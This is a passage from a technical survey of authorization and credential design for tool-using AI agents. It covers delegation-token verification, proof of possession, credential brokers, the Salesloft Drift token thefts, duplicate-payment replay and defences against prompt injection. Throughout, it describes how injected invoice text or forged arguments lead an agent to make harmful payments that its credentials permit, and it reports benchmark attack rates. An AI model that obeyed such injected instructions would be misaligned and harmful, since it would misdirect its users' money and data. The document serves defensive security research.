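| amount up to €200 | amount up to €100 | accepted |
| amount up to €200 | amount exactly €80 | accepted |
| amount up to €200 | amount either €50 or €80 | rejected |
| supplier A, B or C | any supplier except D | rejected |
| any payment reference | no constraint on the reference | rejected |

The third child is narrower than its parent, but the draft has no rule for comparing a list with a range, and the enforcement point must reject any pair without a rule. The last child fails because a token that constrains any argument must list every argument it permits. This child omits the reference, so it would allow only calls without one, while the parent requires one. Both rejections are safe, but developers will have to learn to write constraints in a form that the rules can compare.

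Niyikiza describes the capability rule as the novel part of the design and says its formal verification is still in progress. An automated search of cases with up to eight constraints and eight values found no counterexample, but it didn't cover larger cases. An error in the rule could let an agent widen its own authority.

The linkage rule uses a hash to tie each child token to one parent. Suppose Omar also gives the accounting agent a token for paying supplier B. The accounting agent creates the invoice agent's token from Ana's grant, and Ana later withdraws that grant. Without the hash, the invoice agent could present its token with Omar's grant as the parent. If the key, depth, lifetime and capabilities all fit, the payment would appear to have Omar's authority. The hash matches only Ana's grant, so the enforcement point rejects the substitution.

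For proof of possession, the agent signs each call's tool name and argument values with the key bound to the last token in the chain, so a copied chain is useless without that key.

### The verification algorithm

The enforcement point receives the tokens in order from the root to the last one, along with the call and its signature. It then works through these steps and refuses the call at the first failure:

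1. Confirm that the chain contains at least one token.
2. Check the size of each token and of the whole chain, and reject any repeated token identifier. The recommended limits are 64 KB and 256 KB.
3. Verify the root token's signature with a trusted key. Confirm that the token has depth 0, no parent hash, valid times and all the required fields.
4. For each parent and child in turn, verify the child's signature with the key in the parent. Then check depth, lifetime, capabilities and the parent hash.
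5. Confirm that the number of tokens equals the last token's depth plus one.
6. Compare the call with the last token's tool and argument constraints.
7. Verify the call's signature with the key in the last token. Confirm that it names this token, this tool and these arguments, and that the agent signed it recently.
8. Allow the call.

Of these steps, only the repeated-identifier check requires a network connection. The enforcement point must verify each token's signature before reading the rest of the token, because an attacker could otherwise use a malformed token to overload the software that reads it.

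The algorithm doesn't include every test from the earlier list. AATs have no audience field, and the audience check in step 7 is optional. If a company uses the same tool identifier for its test and real payments systems, the real system could accept a chain meant for the test system. The company can prevent this by requiring the step 7 check or by giving each system its own identifier. The drafts by Asor and by Li and colleagues both put an audience in the token.

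### A chain that claims too much time

Suppose the invoice agent passes some of its work to a helper agent. The helper may pay only up to €100, but the invoice agent's software sets the helper's token to expire at 09:30. The issue times below are also invented.

| | Ana's grant | Invoice agent's token | Helper agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | authorization server | accounting agent | invoice agent |
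| Contains the key of | accounting agent | invoice agent | helper agent |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Suppliers | A, B and C | B | B |
| Limit | €500 | €200 | €100 |
| Issued | 09:00 | 09:02 | 09:05 |
| Expires | 10:00 | 09:15 | 09:30 |

At 09:10, the helper asks to pay supplier B €80. The chain has three tokens of reasonable size, and the root token's signature and times are valid, so the first three steps pass. In step 4, the enforcement point compares the invoice agent's token with Ana's grant and finds nothing wrong. It then compares the helper's token with the invoice agent's:

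| Test on the helper's token | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | made with the invoice agent's key | passes |
| Depth | 2 = 1 + 1 | passes |
| Expiry no later than the parent's | 09:30 ≤ 09:15 | fails |

The enforcement point refuses the call there, before checking the lower payment limit. The attempt to add 15 minutes invalidates the whole token, even though the invoice agent's own authority would have allowed an €80 payment at 09:10.

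An enforcement point that checked only the last token would miss the problem. The helper's token has a genuine signature, the payment is below €100 and the helper can prove that it holds the right key, so the tool would pay the €80 at 09:20, five minutes after the invoice agent's authority had ended. Comparing the helper's token directly with Ana's grant wouldn't help, because €100 is less than €500 and 09:30 is before 10:00. The violation shows up only when each token is compared with the one before it, so *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) also requires the verifier to check every link.

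The full algorithm also requires every token in the chain to be current. At 09:20, it would refuse the call earlier, in step 4, because the invoice agent's token had expired. Comparing the expiry times is still useful because it guarantees that the last token expires no later than any of the others. Without that guarantee, a tool that verified the chain at 09:10 and stored the result until the last token's expiry would keep accepting the helper's payments until 09:30.

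With a macaroon, the same mistake would leave both restrictions in force, "until 09:15" and "until 09:30", so the helper could pay at 09:10 but not at 09:20. This avoids the false refusal, but it raises no error that might lead somebody to investigate the attempted extension. Asor's draft prevents the mistake when the agent creates the token. For each limit, the software keeps the tighter of the parent's value and the requested one, which would give the helper €100 until 09:15.

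### Can an agent reuse its parent's token?

Niyikiza announced the June version of the draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF's) OAuth mailing list. Neil Madden (2026) objected the same day that creating a child token leaves its parent valid. An AAT's recipient gets a copy of every earlier token, whereas a macaroon's recipient never receives the earlier tag. Madden asked what stops the last agent in the chain from replaying an earlier token to an agent further up.

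Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that the parent token stays valid on purpose, because an agent may delegate to several others and still need its own authority. Every AAT is bound to its holder's key, so someone who copies it can't use it without that key. Niyikiza conceded that AATs lack the protection macaroons get from replacing the tag, and promised to add that comparison to the draft.

The rules support most of this answer. Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay supplier C €450, which Ana's grant allows but its own token doesn't. It has a copy of Ana's grant and could try three things:

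- It could present Ana's grant alone, as a chain of one token. The first six steps pass, but step 7 requires a signature made with the accounting agent's key, so the enforcement point refuses the call.
- It could write itself a wider token with Ana's grant as the parent. Step 4 again requires the accounting agent's signature.
- It could send Ana's grant back to the accounting agent along with a request to make the payment. The accounting agent has the right key, so if it agreed, every step would pass.

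The third attempt is closest to what Madden described, and the draft has no rule against it. Its algorithm covers only calls that reach an enforcement point, not messages between agents. If the accounting agent runs the algorithm on incoming requests, it will require proof that the sender holds the key, and the attempt will fail. If it instead treats a genuine token as a sign that the request is legitimate, it becomes a confused deputy. The draft should state that an agent must never act on a token it receives without proof that the sender holds the key.

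The answer also depends on each agent having its own private key. If a developer gives the accounting and invoice agents the same key, the first two attempts succeed as well. Niyikiza replied that the protocol assumes agents don't share keys across a delegation, but the payments tool can't detect whether two agents have the same key. Macaroons avoid this danger because they don't use holder keys, but anyone who copies the invoice agent's macaroon can use it.

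### Valid chains with a bad source or purpose

Every chain depends on the authorization server that signs the first token. An attacker who steals the server's signing key, or an employee who misuses it, can create a grant for €50,000 and derive narrow tokens from it that pass all eight steps. The payments tool can't compare the grant with what Ana wanted, because the grant doesn't contain her signature. AATs have no standard field for the user's identity, so the company has to connect each key to a person in its own records.

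A stolen holder key is less serious but just as hard to detect from the chain. A thief with the accounting agent's key and token has all of that agent's authority and can sign tokens for other agents, up to the chain's maximum depth. These new tokens can't outlast the stolen one, so short lifetimes limit the damage.

A hijacked agent can do harm without breaking any rule. Suppose the injected line in supplier B's invoice leads the accounting agent to pay supplier C €450. The agent could issue a token for exactly that payment, valid for one minute. The token would be correctly attenuated, narrower than Ana's grant in every respect, but the money would still go where the attacker wanted. Each extra agent in a chain is another party whose choices the payments tool has to accept, which is one of Niyikiza's reasons for limiting depth.

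Comparing each child with its parent also doesn't limit the total across several children. Even if Ana wanted to cap total spending at €500, the accounting agent could issue ten tokens for €200 each. Each is narrower than the parent, but together they allow €2,000. Asor's draft leaves limits on the number of children to the system that issues the tokens. An authorization server that signs every token can keep a running total, but an agent that signs its own tokens has to be trusted to do so.

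### Competing drafts

No finished OAuth standard yet provides an attenuated chain that a service can check for itself. The designs above come from individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless renewed. Two other drafts deal mainly with recording the actors. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles for preserving and disclosing the path between agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record actors across several kinds of token.

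| Draft | Approach | Authors' affiliations | Expiry of this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niyikiza | holder makes each token | Tenuo | 17 December 2026 |
| Li and colleagues | holder makes each token | Huawei | 25 January 2027 |
| Asor | holder makes each token | Attenu | 7 March 2027 |
| Hassan | chain of narrowing links in a header | independent | 4 March 2027 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | issuer makes each token and records the limits | Alibaba, Cisco, Okta | 8 December 2026 |
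| Prasad and colleagues | issuer records the actors | Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica, Aryaka | 17 December 2026 |
| McGuinness | common format for recording actors | independent | 1 November 2026 |

Even the most similar designs don't work together yet. The Niyikiza and Asor drafts both use a field called `del_max_depth`, but Niyikiza's sets the highest depth and Asor's sets the number of tokens. A value of 2 would allow a chain of three tokens under Niyikiza's rules but only two under Asor's. Both drafts ask to register the field name in the same public registry, though Asor says the two designs should converge.

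Having so many proposals has made it slower to choose between them. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), one participant in the OAuth working group counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, seven of them about how delegation should work. Others at the June meeting complained that people were proposing solutions before the group had agreed on the problem. One chair said that existing working group documents would take priority, and that new ones needed people willing to implement and deploy them. By August, the group had more than 70 individual drafts before it by one count, according to Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026).

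The IETF has made some progress on delegation. The proposed charter in its *WG Review* would give the OAuth group a work item on delegation to automated agents, including agents that work across organisations. A second IETF group, which works on identity for running programs, has adopted a framework by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. Its authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. But the framework explains how to apply existing standards and doesn't define a new chain format. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, notes that the framework leaves the mechanics of delegation to OAuth.

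A company that needs attenuation now can have its own authorization server issue each narrower token, since Token Exchange is already a standard. The company would have to write its own code to compare the limits, and the payments tool would have to trust that code. A company that prefers AATs should expect the format to change.

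## Who may present a credential, and how often

Narrow limits at every step of a delegation chain don't guarantee that the right agent is making the call. Suppose a debugging log captures the invoice agent's token at 09:03, and a thief who can read the log uses the token to request a payment at 09:10. If it is an ordinary bearer token, the checks on signature, audience, time, scope and delegation all pass, because they cover only the token and the call, and both are valid. The company hasn't revoked the token because nobody knows about the theft.

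Exposed credentials are common around agents. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. In a 2025 attack on Nx, a package for software developers, malicious versions of the package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, using AI tools already installed there to help with the search.

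A sender-constrained token requires proof of possession, as an AAT does, so a copy alone is useless.

### Tying a token to a key

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, standardized a method that works with ordinary web requests:

1. The invoice agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it requests a token, it attaches a proof, a short signed message that contains the public key.
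2. The authorization server verifies the proof and puts a hash of the public key in the access token.
3. For each call, the agent's software signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
4. The payments tool verifies the proof with the public key it contains. It then confirms that the hash of this key matches the one in the token, and compares the other fields with the request.

Decoded, the main part of a proof for a call at 09:10 could look like this:

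```
{
  "jti": "c41e7b90",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1796634600,
  "ath": "hash-of-the-access-token",
  "nonce": "value-from-the-payments-tool"
}
```

The `htm` and `htu` fields give the request's method and address, so a proof for one service fails at another. The `ath` field ties the proof to one token. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't sign a proof, so the payments tool refuses the call.

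If the log also contained a recent proof, the thief could resend the credential and the proof to the same address. The tool can prevent this by storing each proof's identifier (`jti`) for as long as it would accept the proof. All copies of the tool must then share those records, which Fett and colleagues concede isn't always feasible.

Someone who controls the client can also sign proofs with future dates and take them away. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a work computer and uses them later on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. The tool can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the tool supplies. Without a nonce, these proofs work until the access token expires.

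DPoP also leaves two gaps that matter for payments. A tool that doesn't support it will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token, because software normally ignores token fields it doesn't recognise. The proof also doesn't cover the request body, which contains an MCP call's arguments. Encryption protects the body in transit, but a gateway that checks arguments has to decrypt it. An attacker who controlled the gateway could change the supplier or the amount without invalidating the proof. Kasselman and colleagues describe a request signature that also covers a hash of the content, which would expose the change.

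*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, uses the encrypted connection as the proof. With mutual TLS, the client and the server each present a certificate when they connect and prove that they hold the matching private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the agent's certificate in the token. The payments tool compares this hash with the certificate on the connection and returns a 401 if they differ. The tool doesn't need to check who issued the certificate, because it uses the certificate only to identify the key.

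| | DPoP | Certificate binding |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent proves it has the key | on every request | when it opens a connection |
| Protection for the arguments | none from the proof itself | yes, until something decrypts the connection |
| With a gateway that decrypts traffic | works if the address stays the same | the gateway must check the certificate or pass on its details |
| When the agent renews its certificate | no effect | the agent needs a new token |

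Campbell and colleagues let operators decide how a gateway should pass on the certificate's details securely. If the payments tool accepted a header containing those details without verifying it, anyone who could reach the tool directly might be able to forge the header.

Clients send DPoP proofs in HTTP headers, so DPoP doesn't cover tools that don't use HTTP. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes a format that would also work over message queues and other non-HTTP connections.

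### Where the agent gets its key

Key binding achieves little if an operator puts the private key in the same configuration file as the token. *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* (SPIFFE) describes an open standard that gives running programs an identity without a stored password. The invoice agent's name could be `spiffe://ana-company.example/invoice-agent`.

When the agent's process starts, it asks a service on the same machine for its identity. The service examines the process, for instance through properties that the operating system reports, and decides which name it may have. The process therefore doesn't have to log in with a secret. The service then returns a certificate with that name, along with the matching private key, and SPIFFE lets it send replacements over an open connection. An identity can also be a signed JWT, but SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible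 because a thief can replay a stolen JWT.

Kasselman and colleagues apply this approach to agents, giving each exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials. They call static API keys "an antipattern".

A workload identity shows which program is calling, but the company still has to decide what that program may do. The identity is also only as reliable as the check used to issue it, as the stolen-identity test by Dantuluri and Sundi showed. If the issuing service checks only the user account, any other program running under that account can obtain the agent's identity.

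### An attacker inside the agent's process

None of these methods stops an attacker who can run code inside the agent's process. SPIFFE's service delivers the private key unencrypted, so the attacker can copy the key and the token and use them on another machine.

A security chip that signs messages but never releases the key prevents an attacker from copying it. But Fett and colleagues point out that the attacker can still request new proofs while the agent is online and send them from any computer. If the tool requires a nonce, the attacker can use the stolen credential only while they have access to the agent's process.

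*Agent Authenticator* moves the signing to a separate program that the agent can't modify. This program signs only for processes it started. The agent's runtime, which launches the agent and manages its network connections, supplies the service's address from the live connection, so an attacker can't use injected text to obtain a signed login for their own server. High-risk actions also need a person's approval, which can come from another device. The check on processes is weaker on systems that can't reliably report which process started which. Nobody has yet built the full design.

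### Brokers that keep the secret

Many services accept only an API key, which works for anyone who has it. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) observe in *CapSeal* that an agent holding such a key can both use it and reveal it. In their prototype, the agent asks a broker for an action, and the broker carries it out with a key that the agent never receives and so cannot reveal.

Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, sets out how this can work with OAuth. Ana deposits her credentials in the broker's vault. The agent receives a token that lasts an hour at most, is tied to the agent's own key, and contains a reference to the stored credential. On each call, the broker does the following:

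1. It checks the token's signature and expiry.
2. It verifies the DPoP proof.
3. It compares the requested operation with the token's scope.
4. It takes the real credential from the vault.
5. It calls the service with that credential.
6. It returns only the service's response to the agent.

The token can also limit the number of calls, for example to ten. *SUDP* (2026) delegates only a single use of a secret. The user signs a specific operation, and a custodian uses the secret for that operation only.

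Keeping a credential out of the model's text only partly protects it. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* warns that if the agent's program fetches a token for itself at run time, an injected instruction can still cause the token to leak. The agent must also have no other route to the service, as with a gateway.

The table compares how the arrangements fare against three kinds of attacker, assuming that the broker runs outside the agent's process and requires a proof for each call.

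| What the attacker has | Bearer token | Token tied to a key in the process | Token tied to a key in hardware | Secret held by a broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | can use it anywhere | can't use it | can't use it | can't use it |
| Code running in the agent's process | can use the token anywhere | can copy the key and use both anywhere | can make permitted calls while the access lasts | can make permitted calls, but can't copy the secret |
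| Influence over the model through injected text | can cause permitted calls and may obtain the token | can cause permitted calls | can cause permitted calls | can cause permitted calls |

The last row has the same entry in almost every column because an injected instruction doesn't change the agent's identity. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a hijacked agent's credentials stay valid and that every cryptographic check passes.

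### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A broker also stores many secrets in one place, which makes it an attractive target. A series of thefts in August 2025 shows how much damage a break-in at such a store can cause.

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Customers connected Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so Salesloft held OAuth tokens for many organisations. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott based on Salesloft's own findings.

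Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe Google's investigation in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. One query requested up to 10,000 support cases. They then searched the data for further credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and passwords. On 9 August, they used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

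The attackers used genuine tokens, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's platform. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two services but didn't say that tokens had been stolen, as Krebs on Security (2025) reports.

The table gives the likely effect of each check. These are inferences from the published accounts, which don't describe every control that was in place.

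| Check | Likely effect on the thefts |
|---|---|
| Signature, audience and expiry | little, because the tokens were genuine and the attackers also had refresh tokens |
| Proof of possession | would have made the tokens useless, if the attackers couldn't also use the keys |
| Narrower scope | less data within reach of each token |
| A limit on records per hour | a slower export and more time to notice it |
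| Accepting tokens only from Drift's own network addresses | refusal of calls from outside, including those through Tor, a network that hides a caller's location |
| Earlier revocation | an earlier end, but only after someone had noticed the theft |

Proof of possession would probably have done the most to limit the Salesloft Drift breach, but only if the keys had been stored separately. A Google analyst said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. If that access had also let them read or use the keys, they could have signed valid proofs. A broker should therefore separate its customers' secrets, so that one stolen credential doesn't give access to all of them.

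The attackers searched support cases for passwords. A broker can protect the credentials in its vault, but it can't hide a password that a customer has typed into a record the agent is allowed to read.

### One approval, two payments

Even the rightful agent can use a permission too often. The simplest case is token replay, in which someone presents a single-use token again. The service can stop this by keeping a list of used token identifiers.

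*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* describes a failure that such a list misses. In semantic replay, one approval takes effect more often than the user allowed, although no token works more than once. Suppose a user approves a single transfer of $500:

1. The authorization server issues a single-use token, *z*₁.
2. The agent presents *z*₁. The bank transfers $500 and marks the token as used.
3. The bank's reply gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the transfer failed or succeeded.
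4. The agent asks for a new token for the same transfer. The server has recorded only that *z*₁ is used up, so it issues *z*₂.
5. The bank has never seen *z*₂, so it transfers another $500.

Each token was genuine, presented by its rightful holder and used once, but $1,000 has left the account. DPoP doesn't prevent this, because the agent signs a new proof for every attempt.

The researchers measured how often agents repeat requests by giving models from three families 282 high-risk actions. They tested each action with four uncertain outcomes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The model requested an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

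| Uncertain outcome | Runs with a repeated request |
|---|---|
| Lost reply | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

These rates apply only when the outcome is already in doubt, so they don't show how often double payments happen in ordinary work. Repeating the request isn't always a mistake, because if the first transfer failed, an agent that never retried would leave the bill unpaid. So the authorization server needs a way to let the agent retry without letting one approval produce two payments.

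### Counting uses of an approval

The researchers' system, CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of a token. It defines an authorization by three things:

```
authorization = (action, confirmation, budget)
```

The action includes the user, the operation, all its arguments and the target. The confirmation is the occasion when the user agreed, and the budget is the number of uses permitted. The server keeps a permanent record for each pair of action and confirmation, so a second request for the same transfer returns the existing record. Using another agent or starting a new session doesn't create a new budget. If the user wants to send $500 twice, she confirms twice or approves a budget of two.

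Each permitted use starts as *issued*. As described earlier, only one request can move it to *prepared*, which means that the server has admitted it for execution. It becomes *committed* when the server has recorded the bank's receipt. During preparation, the server also calculates an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same however many times the agent retries:

```
key = H(record identifier, number of the use, tool)
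```

Here *H* is a hash function. The agent's software sends the key to the bank with the transfer, and the bank includes it in the receipt. Each attempt must use a new DPoP proof but the same idempotency key.

The table shows what happens if the system crashes at different moments and then tries to finish the transfer.

| Moment of the crash | Recorded state | Recovery | Transfers if the bank recognises the key | Transfers if it doesn't |
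|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preparation | issued | prepares and sends | 1 | 1 |
| After preparation, before the bank acts | prepared | sends again with the same key | 1 | 1 |
| After the bank acts, before the server records the receipt | prepared | sends again with the same key | 1 | 2 |
| After the server records the receipt | committed | does nothing | 1 | 1 |

The server can't tell the two middle rows apart. If it never retried, the second row would end with no transfer, and if it always retries, the third can end with two. Only the bank knows whether it has already made the transfer, so it must store each key with the result and return that result when the key arrives again. It must keep the key for at least as long as a retry is possible.

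The researchers killed and restarted the software in 12,000 test schedules that covered twelve failure points. They found no duplicate effects and no use beyond the budget when the receiving service recognised the key. Duplicates appeared when they switched to a service that didn't recognise it. In separate tests with budgets of one, two, five and ten, every legitimate set of uses still went through, so the system wasn't preventing overuse simply by refusing everything. The three steps together took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

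### What stops semantic replay

The researchers compared CapLease with other defences on 282 workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard decide whether an agent may make a given call. The figures are the shares of cases in which each failure got through.

| Defence | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | New token for a spent approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
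| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use counting only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| *SUDP* | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard decide whether a call is allowed but don't count how often an approval has been used, so they were bound to fail the last two tests. Their 100% figures therefore don't mean that they are badly made. The result for *SUDP* is more informative because its grants already work only once, yet it issued a new grant when the agent asked again under the same confirmation.

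The server ledger in the last row is the researchers' own control. It keeps the same records as CapLease and moves them through the same states. CapLease gives the agent's software a signed document listing the limits, while the ledger gives it only a reference and keeps the details on the server. Both blocked every failure, so the protection comes from the lasting record, and the signed document adds no protection. A company that already has a reliable database could count uses without adopting a new kind of token.

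The same result applies to tokens that a tool can verify offline. If two copies of the payments tool don't share a record of used tokens, each can accept the same token as a first use. An AAT can prove that the invoice agent may pay supplier B €180, but the company still needs a shared record to ensure that the payment is made only once.

To count uses, the server must also recognise when two differently worded requests mean the same thing. If the agent first writes "$500" and then "500.00 USD", a server using a plain comparison would treat them as different actions and could allow both. On 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced such misses from 13.9% to 0.9%, or about three pairs. On another 324 pairs, in which the calls had different effects, the rules never treated two calls as the same, a mistake that could have blocked a legitimate payment.

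An agent that gets a refusal with no explanation may lack the information to choose its next step. In 100 tasks that included attacks, agents safely finished 9 when the system only refused a call, 37 when it gave a structured explanation, and 55 when the system also used the reason to guide a new plan. For a repeated transfer, the most useful reply would be the original receipt, which shows that the bank has already sent the money.

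## Harmful calls made with valid credentials

A payment can pass every test described so far and still be one that Ana didn't want. The tests compare each call with her permission, which she gave before she knew what the morning's invoices would contain. A successful check proves that she permitted the call, but not that she wants it. Similarly, the deletions that Leong's injected texts caused inside a token's folder were permitted but unwanted.

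Ana can't review forty invoices one by one, so her grant has to allow more than she wants done. Harm can then happen in three ways.

| | What happens | Why the calls pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action within scope | an injected line in supplier B's invoice leads the accounting agent to pay supplier C €450 | Ana's grant covers supplier C and that amount |
| Right action, attacker's argument | Ana wants supplier B's invoice paid, but a forged copy gives the attacker's account number | the grant limits the supplier and the amount but not the account |
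| Harmful combination | an agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and sends it to the company's auditor, who should get only totals | the agent may read the rows and may write to the auditor |

The auditor example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). When the agent asks to send the file, the tool, recipient and file name all look ordinary. The violation is in how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

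A credential doesn't show where a tool call's arguments came from or what the agent did earlier, so the enforcement point needs other records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes two graphs that the enforcement point should consult together. One shows who delegated authority to whom, and the other shows where content came from and where it can go.

### Where an argument came from

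Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, replace the agent's standing credential with a short-lived token for each call. A policy engine outside the model issues the token, and a separate gateway checks it before forwarding the call to the tool. In their policy language, a rule for Ana's payments could look like this:

```
grant pay_supplier {
  action: write
  resource: "company/payments"
  intent: [pay_invoice]
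  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [read_invoice]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  deny_groups: [financial_write]
  bound_params: [account]
}
```

The resulting token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The engine issues it only if seven conditions hold:

1. The system has not cut the agent off after earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Every protected argument, here the account number, has an acceptable source.
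4. The purpose that the model declares for the call is on the rule's list.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds a valid token for each step that must come first.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others from the same session.

The declared purpose is weak evidence, because a hijacked agent can declare `pay_invoice` for a forged invoice. The source of the account number is much harder to fake. The policy's author marks the user's task and certain application fields as trusted, and free text from documents and tools as untrusted. AgentCap records the values that each source supplies and rejects any protected argument whose value appears only in untrusted content. The attacker's account number appears only in the forged invoice, so the payment fails. A payment to Supplier B's real account goes through even if that number also appears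 in the invoice, because the company's trusted supplier record contains it.

The same test would miss the payment to supplier C. If Ana's task names suppliers A, B and C, the name "supplier C" and C's account number both have trusted sources. The policy could also require a trusted source for the amount, but it would then refuse legitimate payments, because genuine amounts also come from invoices.

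The trust score can also block legitimate payments. By default it starts at 0.8. Each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal action closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. With the threshold in the rule above, one refusal would lower the score to 0.56 and block further payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions. An attacker could therefore disrupt Ana's payments by planting a single bad account number.

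Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. They used 949 attacked instances from AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and 1,054 from InjecAgent. In each pair of figures, the first is the result without AgentCap and the second is the result with it.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack | Loss on tasks without an attack |
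|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

The paper's headline figure covers only runs under attack, where task completion stayed within 4.18 percentage points of the unprotected agents' rate. On ordinary tasks, which make up most of an agent's work, completion fell by as much as 7.2 points. Each condition ran only once, so small differences, such as GPT-4o's slight gain on AgentDojo, may be chance. The attacks were also fixed in advance and not adapted to AgentCap.

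### Who writes the policy

These results depend heavily on policies that Suresh and Gao wrote by hand. For each AgentDojo domain, they listed every tool with its permitted purposes and marked any protected arguments and untrusted fields. They froze the policies before the final runs and included no rules against particular attack texts, which makes the test fairer. But they wrote the policies knowing the benchmark's user tasks. A company has to write its policy before it knows what its employees will ask for, so its agents would probably have more legitimate calls refused.

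Some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o targeted only the text of the agent's reply, so a check on tool calls couldn't stop them. The rest got through gaps in the policies. Either no policy protected the tool-call argument, or the attacker's value came through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Policies can also contradict themselves. An automated check of a customer-service policy found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another excluded.

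Having a model write the policy saves labour but can make the agent less useful. Progent, whose policies GPT-4o generated at run time, allowed about as many AgentDojo attacks as AgentCap did, but its agents completed only 59.64% of tasks under attack. The generated rules often limited arguments to values that the model had predicted. *ToolFence* (2026) has a second model judge each call instead of using fixed rules. That model receives the user's request and a label showing whether each argument came from the user, a tool or the agent, and is instructed to refuse when in doubt.

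Content labels are another weak point. *Agenra* (2026) describes a policy system that has a formally verified core but relies on the application to label content. It warns that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote.

A value can be wrong even when its label is correct. Suppose the agent takes supplier B's account number from last year's contract, and B has since changed banks. The contract is a trusted internal document and there was no attack, but the money goes to the wrong account. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, built 50 cases in which a trusted source supplies a value that the user never asked for. A check on sources alone let all 50 through. Their system, IntentFlow, also compares each value with the user's request, and stopped all 50 while allowing 50 legitimate calls.

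The researchers gave IntentFlow the correct intentions for these cases, so the result doesn't show how well software can infer them from a request. A separate test suggests this can be difficult. When requests referred to network addresses that the system often couldn't identify, it completed only 14 of 30 legitimate tasks. Asking the user about unclear cases raised the number to 28, assuming the user always answered correctly.

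IntentFlow also leaves message content largely unprotected. In the main test, 24 of 200 attacks succeeded, and all 24 changed content such as an email's subject or a file's text. An attacker could still put a fraudulent request into an email to the right person.

### Forbidden combinations

Checking arguments one call at a time can't catch the file for the auditor, because both the reading and the sending have acceptable arguments. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a record of the session that the agent can't alter. It lists the types of action the agent has already taken, such as reading confidential data. The policy contains a set *X* of pairs that must not occur in the same session, and the enforcement point applies this rule to each new action *a*:

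```
refuse a  if  {type(a), h} ∈ X  for some earlier action type h
```

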